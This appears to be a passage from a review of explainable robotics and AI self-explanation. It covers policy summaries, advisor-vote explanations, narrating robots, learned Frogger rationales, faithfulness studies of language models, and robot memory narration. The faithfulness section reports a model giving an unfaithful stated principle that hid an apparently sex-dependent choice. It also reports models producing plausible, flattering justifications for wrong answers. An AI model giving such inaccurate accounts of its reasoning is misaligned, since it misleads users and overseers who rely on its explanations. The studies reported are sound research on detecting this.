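When a worker asks, "Why didn't you inspect the part?", the system looks up the state at the time, in which the belt was running and the camera had detected nothing. It then searches the graph for nearby states in which the arm does inspect. The closest one has the belt running and a part detected. Both states share *C*₁ (the belt is running), so the system leaves it out and reports the difference: the arm didn't inspect the part because it hadn't detected one. The worker, who saw the part go by, now knows to check the camera rather than the arm. The system can't identify a dirty lens as the cause unless somebody wrote a predicate for that.

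The answer "I wait when I don't detect a part" is shorter than the code but slightly wrong. The code would also make the arm wait if the belt stopped with a part in view, but that never happened during the shift. A listener who took the answer as the complete rule would expect the arm to inspect the part in that case. The method learns from a record of what happened, so it has trouble with cases that only the program's text covers.

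### How far a short description can be wrong

A description of when a robot takes an action can overstate, by including states in which the robot doesn't take it, or understate, by leaving out states in which it does. Both are easy to express as error rates.

A controller can balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. In a made-up record of 1,000 moments, one such controller pushes right 400 times. The description "I push right when the pole leans right" applies to 450 of the moments, and the controller pushes right in 360 of those. The description therefore misses 40 of the 400 pushes, an understatement rate of 10 percent. It also wrongly covers 90 of the 600 moments without a push to the right, an overstatement rate of 15 percent. Adding a predicate for how fast the pole is falling would probably lower both rates but make the sentence longer. Somebody has to decide how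 much error to accept for a shorter answer, and a factory worker might choose differently from the engineer who has to certify the machine.

Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on hand-written conditional logic, tabular reinforcement learning (which stores a learned value for each action in each situation) and deep reinforcement learning (which trains a neural network). They compared its descriptions with experts' descriptions in three tasks: delivery, pole-balancing and inspection of parts on a conveyor. An expert's description is a sensible standard for the length and wording of an answer, but a weaker one for its truth, because a learned controller can balance the pole in a way the expert didn't expect. Measuring error rates against the controller's own record avoids this problem. Hayes and Shah did not test the answers on listeners, so the paper's claim that the system helps non-experts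 find faults rests on the demonstrations.

Finding the shortest exact description also becomes slow as the number of predicates grows. With *n* predicates there are 2ⁿ combinations of yes and no, and 3ⁿ possible "and" phrases, since each predicate can appear as true, appear as false or be absent. Ten predicates give 1,024 combinations and 59,049 phrases, while twenty give about a million combinations and 3.5 billion phrases. Exact minimisation can therefore take exponential time, so a robot that has to answer while somebody waits may need an approximate method that gives a longer sentence than necessary.

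The more serious limit is that the system can describe behaviour only with predicates that a person thought of beforehand. The trained network discussed earlier, for example, may stop the robot for dark floor instead of for trolleys. If the programmer wrote a predicate for "an obstacle is near" but none for the colour of the floor, the system will report that the robot stops when an obstacle is near. If the record contains no obstacle on pale floor and no dark floor without an obstacle, both error rates will be zero, even if the network is responding to the floor. Adding a predicate for dark floor wouldn't help, because the record would fit both descriptions. An engineer would have to put a trolley on pale floor and see whether the robot stops.

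### Explaining a vote

A controller built from parts that already mean something to people avoids some of this guesswork. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) describes an indoor robot whose controller, SemaFORR, chooses one move or turn at a time. SemaFORR first applies a few strict rules. One sends the robot toward the target if nothing is in the way, and another rules out moves that would bring it too close to an obstacle. If these rules leave more than one action, small procedures called Advisors each score every remaining action from 0 to 10, and the controller picks the action with the highest total. Each Advisor stands for one consideration, such as getting close to the target or keeping away from obstacles.

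The WHY program turns the scores into sentences. It can't use the raw scores, because an Advisor that gives 10 to one action and almost nothing to the others has expressed a much stronger preference than one that gives 8, 9 and 10 to three of them. WHY therefore subtracts the Advisor's average score and divides by the standard deviation of its scores:

*t* = (score for the chosen action − average score) / standard deviation

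Korpan and colleagues work through an example with four Advisors and four actions. The robot chooses the fourth, a move of 1.6 metres forward:

| Advisor | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | *t* for action 4 | Phrase for this value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 | want |
| Get far from obstacles | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 | somewhat want |
| Use well-travelled areas | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 | somewhat don't want |
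| Go somewhere unfamiliar | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 | don't want |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | | |

WHY leaves out Advisors whose *t* lies between −0.75 and 0.75 because they contribute little. Using the two that remain, the robot explains that it "decided to move forward a lot" to get close to the target, although it doesn't want to go somewhere it has been.

These words come from the scores used to choose the action, so they are far better founded than a guess based on a camera image. The table also makes it possible to test a reason by removing its scores. Without the scores for closeness to the target, action 4 falls to 12 points and action 3 wins with 20, so the stated reason did affect the choice. But an Advisor below the cut-off can still affect a close vote. The explanation left out the preference for keeping away from obstacles, and without those scores actions 3 and 4 tie at 12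 points each. SemaFORR breaks ties at random, so the robot would have made the same move only half the time.

The stated objection is also a poor guide to what the robot nearly did. Its closest alternative was action 3, which lost by one point. The preference for unfamiliar places gave action 3 only one point more than action 4, while the preference for well-travelled areas, which the explanation doesn't mention, gave it eight more. A listener who wants to know why the robot didn't choose action 3 needs a comparison of those two columns. The example supports WHY's treatment of "Why not do something else?" as a separate question.

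WHY also answers "How sure are you that this is the right decision?" It measures how far the Advisors agree using the formula *G* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the available points that the chosen action received. Here *p* is 22/40 and *G* is about 0.5, its maximum, so the robot reports that it isn't sure because "my reasons conflict". The wording suits this case, but the formula gives the same result for *p* and 1 − *p*. If every Advisor gave the winning action 1 point out of 10, *G* would be 0.18, and the matching phrase would be "I've got many reasons". The robot's confidence also comes entirely from the vote and does not reflect how often similar moves have brought it to its target, which is probably what a companion walking beside it wants to know.

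### R5, the muttering robot

A robot can answer questions only if somebody asks them, and many people who meet a robot have had no introduction to it and don't know what it can be asked. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, were interested in these unplanned encounters, and argued that dialogue takes computing power as well as the listener's time and attention. Their group at the University of Bath instead built a robot that reports its decisions continuously without being asked.

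The robot, called R5, is a small tracked vehicle that searches a space for people. Its planner, which Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson (2016), in *Instinct*, designed for cheap processors with very little memory, doesn't work out a route in advance. It holds a fixed set of "drives", each with a priority and a releaser, which is the set of sensor conditions that switches the drive on. Usually many times a second, the planner checks the releasers and gives control to the released drive with the highest priority. R5 has six drives:

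| Drive | What releases it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Priority rises with time; the robot must be near an obstacle | Shuts down for a fixed time to save power |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving but its head isn't scanning | Starts scanning |
| Detect Human | Heat, an obstacle ahead, and enough distance since the last person found | Moves and flashes coloured lights |
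| Emergency Avoid | An infrared sensor picks up something close | Reverses and turns |
| Roam | The robot isn't asleep | Drives around, avoiding obstacles |

Suppose R5 is roaming and comes near a person's legs. Its heat sensor responds, which satisfies the releaser for Detect Human, and that drive takes over from Roam. R5 stops and flashes its lights to make the person move, because the heat sensor needs movement to confirm that somebody is present. An onlooker who sees this has no way of knowing that the robot is waiting for them to move.

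The planner produces a report every time a part of the plan starts, succeeds, fails, hits an error, remains in progress or reads a sensor. These reports come from the same code that selects the action, so they can't describe a decision the planner didn't make. They need translating because the planner refers to parts of the plan by number to save memory. R5 sent its reports over a wireless link to a computer, which could show the plan as a diagram and highlight each part as it ran.

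Before trying speech, Wortham and colleagues tested this display in two experiments. In the first, held online, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot, about half of them with the diagram beside it. In the second, at a science centre in Bristol, 55 adult visitors watched the real robot in a pen, with a monitor that the researchers switched on only some of the time. Everybody then answered questions such as what the robot was doing and why its lights flashed. One researcher, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the accuracy of each person's mental model, meaning their understanding of how the robot behaves.

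| | Video, no display | Video with display | Real robot, no display | Real robot with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was "thinking" | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display nearly doubled accuracy in both experiments, with p-values of 0.0065 and 0.0013. The groups in Bristol were less closely matched than the online groups, and the visitors who saw the display were eight years younger on average, but age is an unlikely explanation because the results were similar in both settings. Unlike the ratings in most studies of robot explanations, these scores compare what people believed with what the program did. Such scores can measure whether an explanation informs people, provided that the correct answers are known.

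Many people still misunderstood what the robot was doing, including some with degrees in science or engineering. One thought it was building a 3D map and might then throw something into a bucket. Another suggested it was looking for certain colours. The diagram showed the name of the active drive without explaining it, and people guessed the rest from objects in the pen and what they already believed about robots.

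A monitor is no use when the robot moves around a building or when a person can't see the screen. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) therefore had the robot speak its decisions aloud as it made them. Speech is much slower than a diagram. The planner can go through several cycles in the time it takes to say "detect human", so a robot that spoke every report would soon be describing decisions from minutes ago. The robot must leave out most of what its planner does and, above all, avoid repeating a step still in progress.

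In initial experiments, Wortham and Rogers found that speech was associated with a significant improvement in observers' understanding, similar to the effect of the display. Speech had no significant effect on their emotional response, though it may have made them feel slightly more positive about the robot.

Muttering is closer to narration than to explanation. From "Detect human", a listener learns which drive has control, and its purpose is fairly clear, but not which sensor reading released it or which lower-priority drive lost control. The name also implies more than the robot has established, because heat near an obstacle releases the drive before the robot has confirmed anything. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson concede that an animal could pass the confirmation too. The robot reports the planner's choice accurately, but the name somebody gave that choice can mislead people about what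 is in front of the robot.

Other researchers have made robots talk through their reasoning in fuller sentences. *What robots want* (2021) describes a robot that produces "inner speech" from explicit rules and says it aloud while working with a partner. Each trial had one version with the speech and one without, and the partner reported whether the robot's behaviour had been transparent. This measures the partner's belief that the behaviour could be reproduced. The R5 studies provide more evidence about whether such a belief is justified, because they marked people's accounts against the program.

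Wortham's doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds* (2018), brought together the R5 experiments and larger online ones. Speech and the visual display both made people's accounts of the robot significantly more accurate, but average accuracy did not exceed 59 percent in any experiment. Among people watching on video, speech also greatly increased the number who said they understood the robot. In the 2017 video experiment, the display had raised accuracy without significantly changing how many people said this. Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones. R5's speech came from its planner, but a listener would probably feel just as confident about a robot whose sentences came from somewhere else.

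## The Frogger player: explanations learned from how people talk

Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a system that, unlike R5, learned its explanations from people. It comments on *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log. A program can learn this game by reinforcement learning. Its explanation of a move could then be accurate but useless to most people, as in this example from *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017): "the action had the highest Q value given this state". A Q value is the program's estimate of the total reward that will follow from an action.

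The researchers decided to explain each move "as if a human had performed the behavior", and later called the resulting sentences rationales. A rationale is a plausible reason for an action, produced without consulting the process that chose it. They dropped their first term, "rationalization", partly because it can suggest making excuses.

### Players who thought aloud

For the 2017 system, 12 people recorded themselves playing Frogger and talking through their moves, which produced 225 pairs of a move and a reason. From these the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences and determines which kind of sentence fits which situation. They then used the grammar to grade a network's sentences, counting a sentence as right if it was the kind the grammar would have produced. On three versions of the game board, the network was right 69 to 80 percent of the time,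 while always choosing the most common kind of sentence would have scored 17 to 20 percent. The score measures agreement with human players, so a high score is no evidence about the program that plays the game.

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained their system on what people said instead of using a grammar. Sixty people played a modified Frogger that paused for ten seconds after every move and switched on the player's microphone. The player explained the move, software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the text. A "redo" button reused the last explanation when someone repeated a move. After the game, players stepped through replays of every move and could edit their explanations again. The researchers collected more than 2,000 examples this way and didn't clean them by hand. Some transcription errors presumably survived,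 because the system produced a sentence about waiting until "the laws are aligned", where a player must have said "logs".

The network that learned from these examples is a type that engineers used at the time to translate between human languages. Its input is the game board written out as a string of symbols, followed by the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left. One half of the network turns this string into numbers, and the other half uses the numbers to write a sentence word by word. Training adjusts the network until its sentences resemble what players said in similar situations.

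The researchers trained two networks. The "focused-view" network received only the seven-by-seven square of cells around the frog. The "complete-view" network received the whole board, but each cell had a 20 percent chance of containing a dummy symbol, which made the network less likely to rely on accidental patterns. The focused-view network tended to write short sentences about the next step, while the complete-view network wrote longer ones that seemed to refer to later steps.

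### Two reasons for one move

The two networks generated different explanations for the same move to the right. The focused-view network generated "I had cars to the left and in front of me" and gave the need to avoid them as the reason for moving. The complete-view network generated "I moved right to be more centered", which would leave more time to react to cars from either side. The explanations differed because the translation networks had received different views of the board, not because of any difference in the player.

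In symbols, the sentence *r* depends on the board *s* and the move *a*:

*r* = *f*(*s*, *a*)

The formula does not include the player's policy π, which chooses the move. Two players that make the same move on the same board therefore always get the same sentence, even if they chose the move in different ways. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues present this as a feature in *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents* (2018), because the system works "regardless of how the decisions are made by a black box AI".

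Suppose one player is a program whose Q values for this board are 2.6 for right, 1.9 for down, −3.8 for left and −4.1 for up. It moves right because that move has the highest value. A second player always moves right, whatever is on the board. The focused-view network receives the same input in both cases and generates the same sentence about avoiding cars. The sentence is false for the second player. An engineer could find out whether it is true for the first only by taking the cars off the board and checking whether the program still moves right.

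### What listeners preferred

In 2017 Ehsan and colleagues asked 53 people to imagine living under a protective dome and depending on robots to fetch their food. The participants watched videos of three robots that made identical moves. One gave rationales, one announced its actions ("I will move right") and one displayed utility values, the kind of numbers a learning program compares when choosing a move. Participants most often ranked the robot with rationales first and the robot with numbers last. One participant said the first robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot". Only the numbers were related to how such a program decides, although they explain little to someone who doesn't know what they measure.

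The 2019 paper reports two larger studies. In the first, 128 people watched videos of five moves, each with three rationales. One came from the network, one was a random choice from the players' sentences, and one was the sentence that three researchers had agreed was the best a player had given for that move. Half the participants saw focused-view rationales and half saw complete-view ones. They rated each rationale from 1 to 5 on whether it

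- made them confident in the character's ability,
- looked as if a human had made it,
- adequately justified the action, and
- helped them understand why the character behaved as it did.

The network's sentences scored higher than the random ones on all four measures, but lower than the best human ones. A random sentence is easy to beat because it may mention a log while the frog is on the road. Ehsan and colleagues say the comparison shows only that their rationales are not nonsense.

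In the second study, 65 other people compared the two versions directly:

| Question | Preferred focused view | Preferred complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Which makes you more confident in the player? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want from a companion robot that had made a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want from one that did something unexpected? | 18 | 45 |

People liked the complete-view rationales for their detail and apparent foresight. One participant wanted them after a mistake to "fix a problem within that reasoning". But the translation network produced the reasoning, so a repair based on it could easily address something the player never did. Complete-view rationales also leave more room for this kind of error. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a program with a simple table of Q values plays well when it receives data on only a small area around the frog. A complete-view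 rationale for such a program could mention a truck outside that area, even though the program had no data about it.

The ratings also can't show that anybody understood a machine better, because the frog's moves in these studies came from human players. Participants who said a rationale had helped them understand "the agent" were judging a person's move paired with a reason generated by a network.

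### Quick, relatable reasons and the faults they hide

Ehsan and colleagues defend rationales by comparing them with how people talk. People often aren't conscious of why they do things and make up a plausible reason when asked, yet listeners still learn something from it. Rationales also require no expertise, create rapport and arrive fast enough for someone working beside a robot. The researchers suggest adding other kinds of explanation when the listener needs an accurate account.

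Speed is a modest advantage, because the WHY program also does its arithmetic on its Advisors' scores quickly. A stronger argument is that rationale generation also works for a trained network whose parts have no names, where WHY's method can't be used. The comparison with people seems weaker the more machines differ from them. When a friend makes up a reason, it is often close to the truth because people want and notice similar things, but a trained player may respond to something that no person would notice.

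Sakai and Nagai give an example from medicine. If a program diagnoses influenza and names joint pain as the basis, people are satisfied because they would have reasoned the same way. If it names a scraped knee, nobody is convinced, even if the scrape was an important basis for the diagnosis. A network trained on doctors' spoken reasons would almost certainly say "joint pain" in both cases, so the hospital would not learn that its program had a fault, which is the kind of hidden failure Sun warns about. One Frogger participant judged rationales by whether they matched the reasons the participant would have given. By that standard, an explanation of a faulty decision rates higher when it leaves out the fault.

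Listeners are unlikely to tell genuine explanations from unfaithful ones without help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw one kind of explanation at a time rated answers as equally trustworthy whether the explanations were genuine or unfaithful. In another study it cites, explanations made users rely more on a language model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

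### "I wanted" and "I thought"

The frog's sentences contain phrases such as "I needed" because the people who supplied the training sentences talk that way. Listeners may also expect such phrases. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle argue, as summarised in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), that people assign human-like traits to machines and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour, mainly beliefs, wishes and intentions.

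de Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, looked for these attributions in the wording of people's own explanations. The signs can be easy to miss. Somebody who says "the robot turned round because it thought the door was locked" openly attributes a belief to it. "The robot turned round because the door was locked" has no such verb, but it still implies that the robot had somehow registered the lock. A rule that robots must never say "I thought" would therefore not stop listeners from attributing beliefs to them.

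*People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) reports one survey in which 54 people explained what self-driving cars did in 14 scenarios, and another in which 356 people judged such explanations. The participants favoured explanations that gave the car a purpose. This need not mean that they thought the car had a mind. Datteri (2025) distinguishes explaining a robot's behaviour in terms of purposes from believing that it has a mind, and points out that few studies have asked people about that belief. Someone can say that a chess program "wants" the queen and correctly predict its next move without believing that it wants anything.

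Whether a robot may say "I wanted" or "I thought" can then depend on what the verb stands for in the machine. In the WHY program's explanations, "want" stands for an Advisor's score, and removing that score can change the robot's move. In "I thought the belt was off", the verb could stand for a stored value that was wrong. It is useful there because it tells a worker about the robot's error, which "the belt was off" would not. The "I needed" in a Frogger rationale doesn't correspond to anything in the player.

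Sakai and Nagai mention a method that splits a learned Q value into parts, one for each source of reward. If the value of 2.6 for moving right consisted of 0.4 for progress and 2.2 for not getting hit, then "I wanted to avoid getting hit" would describe a quantity that the program used, but a reader still wouldn't know which car mattered.

### Asking a language model why it answered

Millions of people now ask language models to explain their answers. Unlike the Frogger system, a language model uses the same network to write the answer and the explanation, so information about the decision could reach the explanation. But the model has also learned from human writing which reasons people usually give. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) examines whether a model makes true claims about itself because they are true or only because of correlations it learned separately.

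Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations are useful without assuming they are faithful. They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Twenty-eight students saw a question, the answer from GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model) and a related follow-up question. The students had to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, even if they expected it to be wrong, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation, which was either step-by-step reasoning written before the answer or a justification written after it.

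| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence | 3.21 | 4.38 |

With the explanations, participants made about two more correct predictions in every hundred, and their confidence rose by more than a point on a five-point scale. Chance or practice could explain the gain in correct predictions, since there were so few participants and the explanations always came in the second phase, but the rise in confidence is much harder to attribute to either.

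The students' notes suggest when an explanation helps. In one case, GPT-4's explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, which gave the student a criterion to apply to a follow-up question about guaranteed school lunches. Other explanations didn't mention the condition that the follow-up changed, and some were misleading. One student read a comparison of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this note to illustrate how an explanation can be persuasive without being diagnostic, and can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

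Language models that took the same test in place of the students appeared to gain far more, about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Much of this gain came from a greater willingness to commit to an answer, which was also the explanations' main effect on the students. Unlike the students, the models could decline to guess, and the scoring counted that as a wrong answer. In one typical condition, explanations raised the weaker model's rate of guessing from 57 to 91 percent, but its accuracy when it did guess rose only from 84 to 88 percent.

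### Better than an outsider's guess

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found stronger evidence for self-explanations in a test of 18 newer models on 7,000 pairs of cases. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a real patient who differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

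gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, for example, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or a third. The models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 percent.

Mayne and colleagues also had other models write explanations for the same answers. Like the Frogger network, these models had access to the input and output but not to the process in between. The original models' own explanations helped the predictors more, even when the other model was stronger. A self-explanation therefore seems to contain something that a rationale lacks. That could be information about the particular decision or a reflection of general habits, since a model that gives a lot of weight to age may also tend to write about age.

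Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Under its stated principle it should have stayed on course again, so the explanation failed a counterfactual test. A reader who trusted the explanation would have missed that the choice apparently depended on the victims' sex. Such concealed bias was not the usual pattern, however. In a task about predicting people's income, explanations were more often misleading when education or occupation changed, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference.

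### Doubts about the explanations and about the tests

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), calls self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". It gives three reasons. First, a language model has no access to the process that generates its output, so its explanation is unlikely to be real introspection. Second, asking for an explanation can change the answer it is supposed to explain. Third, models tend to agree with their users and make things up, so they can produce a coherent justification for a wrong answer. The first reason seems too strong given Mayne and colleagues' comparison with outside writers, unless general habits account for the whole difference. The other two are compatible with that comparison.

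The position paper also criticises the usual tests of faithfulness. A model can answer the same question differently on two runs, and even a missing comma can change its answer, so when a tester edits a question and gets a new answer, the change may be only noise. This criticism applies to the swerving example, because Mayne and colleagues recorded one answer per question. But chance is a less likely explanation there, since another model, Claude Opus 4.5, behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

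Training models to explain themselves faithfully is harder than training the Frogger network, which had a fixed collection of human sentences to imitate. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that no such collection can exist for faithful explanations, because the right explanation depends on the model's own decisions and how they change when the input is altered. Its method therefore takes its training signal from counterfactual tests. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to predict how their own answers would change. Some faithfulness may arise without such training. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* describes a model that learned a decision task and scored 0.83 for the faithfulness of its self-descriptions, although it was never explicitly trained to report on itself.

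Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend judging self-explanations by whether they help people act well, but they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. One of their proposals partly avoids this problem by treating the text as an argument instead of a report about the model. A model could list the clinical evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, who can check the evidence against the patient. Ehsan's rationales can work the same way, since anyone can check on the Frogger board whether the path ahead was clear. An engineer repairing the program would still need to know what caused its moves.

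## RONAR and H-EMV: language models that narrate robot recordings

Like the Frogger network, a language model can describe a machine's actions without having chosen them, provided it has a recording. A recording contains far more evidence than a game board and a move, but it is hard to convert into a form the model can use.

### Why a log doesn't fit in a prompt

In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) recorded a wheeled, one-armed robot called Stretch doing chores in a home, such as putting a cup in the sink. The recordings contain colour and depth images, joint positions, wheel movements, plan steps and diagnostic messages. Each source runs at its own rate, so an image seldom has a joint reading with the same time stamp. The researchers divided time into steps of 0.2 seconds and gave each step the nearest reading from every source. An average run lasted less than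 three and a half minutes but still came to 1,018 steps.

Months of a robot's work are much harder to fit into a prompt. When Bärmann and colleagues described 50 simulated household episodes in text, a question about them required a prompt of more than a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read). A description of 100 episodes exceeded the model's limit. The computation also grows with the square of the prompt's length, and the paper cites studies in which models failed to use everything in a long prompt.

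### REFLECT and the dropped pot

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) turns the recording into short text before passing it to a language model. An object detector identifies the objects in the camera images, and fixed rules turn their positions into relations. For example, one object is "inside" another if more than half of its measured points lie within the other's outline. Another program labels sounds. The system keeps a moment only if the objects or their relations changed, a sound began or ended, or the robot finished a step of its plan.

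In one simulated failure, a robot was supposed to boil water. Shortened, the end of its record looks like this:

```
00:34  pick up pot              pot is inside robot gripper
00:36  move to stove burner     nothing is inside robot gripper; something drops
00:44  put pot on burner        nothing is inside robot gripper
```

The language model starts with only the situation at the end of each step and judges whether the step succeeded, answering yes or no. It answers yes for the steps up to picking up the full pot and no for the step that should have put the pot on the burner. It then receives the earlier lines and uses them to explain that the robot dropped the pot at 00:36. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, the model looks for a mistake in the plan, such as turning on the wrong burner.

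Liu and colleagues tested the system on 100 simulated failures and 30 real ones. For failures in carrying out a plan, human evaluators judged these shares of the explanations correct and informative:

| Version | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.4% | 68.8% |
| Without sound | Not reported | 50.0% |
| Without checking step by step | 46.5% | 43.8% |
| Language model condenses the record freely | 55.8% | 37.5% |

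The simulation figures are inflated because the system was given perfect object detection. The last row matters most for later systems. In one case, a robot failed to fetch an egg because the fridge was closed. When a language model summarized the record without fixed rules, it included the empty gripper but left out the closed fridge, so the explanation also omitted the fridge.

The explanations also helped a planning program repair failures. It completed 79 percent of the failed simulated tasks with them and 42 percent without them. This is better evidence than the evaluators' judgments because each task has a clear outcome.

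### How RONAR narrates a chore

The system that Wang and colleagues built, RONAR, narrates while the robot works and includes the robot's own joint readings. To choose moments worth describing, it adds up movement until the total since the last chosen moment passes a threshold:

Σₖ Σₐ [*N*(λₐ,ₖ) + *N*(*x*ₐ,ₖ)] > 80

*k* runs over the time steps since the last chosen moment, and *a* over driving, turning, camera movement and arm movement. λ measures how much the camera image shifted, and *x* how far the part itself moved. *N* converts each value into standard deviations above its average for that task, and values below average don't count. If the arm usually moves 1 centimetre per step with a standard deviation of half a centimetre, a move of 2 centimetres adds 2 to the total. RONAR also chooses a moment whenever the robot moves to another step of its plan.

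This reduces the 1,018 steps to about 30, but only 62 percent of the failures occurred within 1.5 seconds of a chosen moment. Using plan steps alone caught 57 percent with 12 moments, so the movement formula added little. The formula may work poorly for failures because a robot stuck against a chair hardly moves, so the total grows slowly. A later moment can still show that something went wrong, but the language model then has to infer how it happened.

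For each chosen moment, RONAR takes the sharpest image within a second and writes three summaries. The environment summary lists nearby objects with their distances and relations, for example a stool 0.93 metres in front of the robot. The planning summary gives the task, the current step and the outcome of earlier steps. For the internal summary, a language model receives the limits of each joint and puts the readings into words:

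| Reading | RONAR's wording |
|---|---|
| Arm at 19.23 percent of its maximum extension | "My arm is mostly retracted and not moving much" |
| Lift at 54.59 percent of its maximum height | "My arm is raised to about halfway up" |
| Rotation of −0.00187 radians per second | "I am turning right very slowly" |

No programmer had to write a predicate for "mostly retracted", which saved work. But the rotation speed in the last row is so low that the robot would need almost an hour to turn once. The reading is probably sensor noise, and a hand-written threshold would have reported no turn.

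Another call to the language model combines the summaries into a narration. The model also receives all of RONAR's earlier narration so that it doesn't repeat itself. The user chooses the level of detail. Alert mode mentions only what needs attention, info mode gives a few sentences without numbers, and debug mode includes the readings and the names of parts.

### Did the narration help?

Wang and colleagues compared RONAR with other methods on recordings that contained more than 70 failures. Experts marked RONAR's explanations as correct about 11 percent more often than REFLECT's, but REFLECT had to work without sound because Stretch has no microphone. A language model given all the raw data in one prompt also did about 11 percent worse than RONAR. RONAR's explanations were 19 percent better with joint and plan data than with images alone.

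Twenty-four people then rated narrations from 1 to 5. RONAR scored 4.50 overall, the raw-data prompt 4.13 and REFLECT 2.81. Participants saw only an image beside each narration, so they could judge how informative it sounded but could hardly check its accuracy.

A second, more useful test measured how well the same people could diagnose failures. Each person watched four recorded failures through four different displays and typed when each failure happened and what caused it. Three robot experts marked the explanations. The displays were plain video, video with graphs of every sensor, video with RONAR's chosen images, and video with both the chosen images and narration. People did best with the narration, although its gain over plain video was mainly in speed. The sensor graphs didn't make them more accurate than video alone. In one recording, the robot's arm had caught on a chair outside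 the camera's view, and most participants thought the robot couldn't find the sink. RONAR's narration had included the extended arm and a warning of an obstruction.

The test shows that narration helps people find and explain a failure, which should make recovery easier. The paper calls this more efficient failure recovery, but nobody in the study repaired or restarted a robot.

### H-EMV: searching a tree of memories

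RONAR describes events as they happen. Someone who asks about last month needs a system that can find the right few seconds in a long history. Bärmann and colleagues built H-EMV for this purpose. It arranges the recording as a tree, with images, sounds and joint readings at the bottom. Above them are lists of objects and their relations, then events, then the goals those events served. A language model groups the goals and summarises each group, then groups the summaries, until one entry covers the whole history. One branch of such a tree might look like this:

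```
March and April: household tasks and demonstrations
    12 April: tidied the kitchen and served drinks
        10:02-10:09  brought a drink to a visitor
            10:04  grasped a cup on the counter
                cup is on counter; kettle is near cup
                    camera image, joint angles, speech
```

Suppose the visitor asks, "What colour was the cup you gave me on 12 April?" The language model that answers starts with only the top line. It can issue commands to open an entry, close it or search below it. It opens the top entry, finds 12 April and searches that day for "visitor" and "cup", which opens the lines down to 10:04. None of the text mentions a colour, so the model sends the camera image to a vision-language model with the question "What colour is the cup?" That model returns "green", and the robot gives the visitor that answer. The rest of the two months stays closed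 and takes up no space in the prompt.

The researchers tested H-EMV on 30 questions about ARMAR-7, a humanoid from the same family as the kitchen robot that Zhu and colleagues used. The recordings covered 3.3 hours of activity over two months.

| Method | Correct | At least partly correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in one prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43% | 53% | 227,000 |
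| H-EMV, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33% | 73% | 10,500 |
| H-EMV, GPT-4o | 43% | 70% | 12,800 |

The tree reduced token use much more clearly than it improved the answers. On 50 simulated episodes with perfect object data, H-EMV answered 37 percent of questions correctly, against 24 percent for the single prompt, and used about a hundredth of the tokens. Its advantage grew with longer histories. H-EMV still got most questions at least partly wrong, so a robot using it can't be relied on to report its past accurately.

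### Learning what to forget

A tree that keeps everything will eventually fill the robot's storage. Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, gave each entry an expiry time. Raw observations last 15 minutes by default and goals last a day, and the default lifetime doubles at each level above that. When an entry expires, a language model gives it a relevance score α, and the system extends its life:

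new expiry time = old expiry time + α × default lifetime

A goal with a score of 3 therefore lasts three more days, while one with a score of 0 disappears. The model bases its scores on written rules that it learns from complaints. When ARMAR-7 couldn't name the people it had met, a user replied that this "would have been important". Later, the robot named a person it had met in the kitchen and gave the date.

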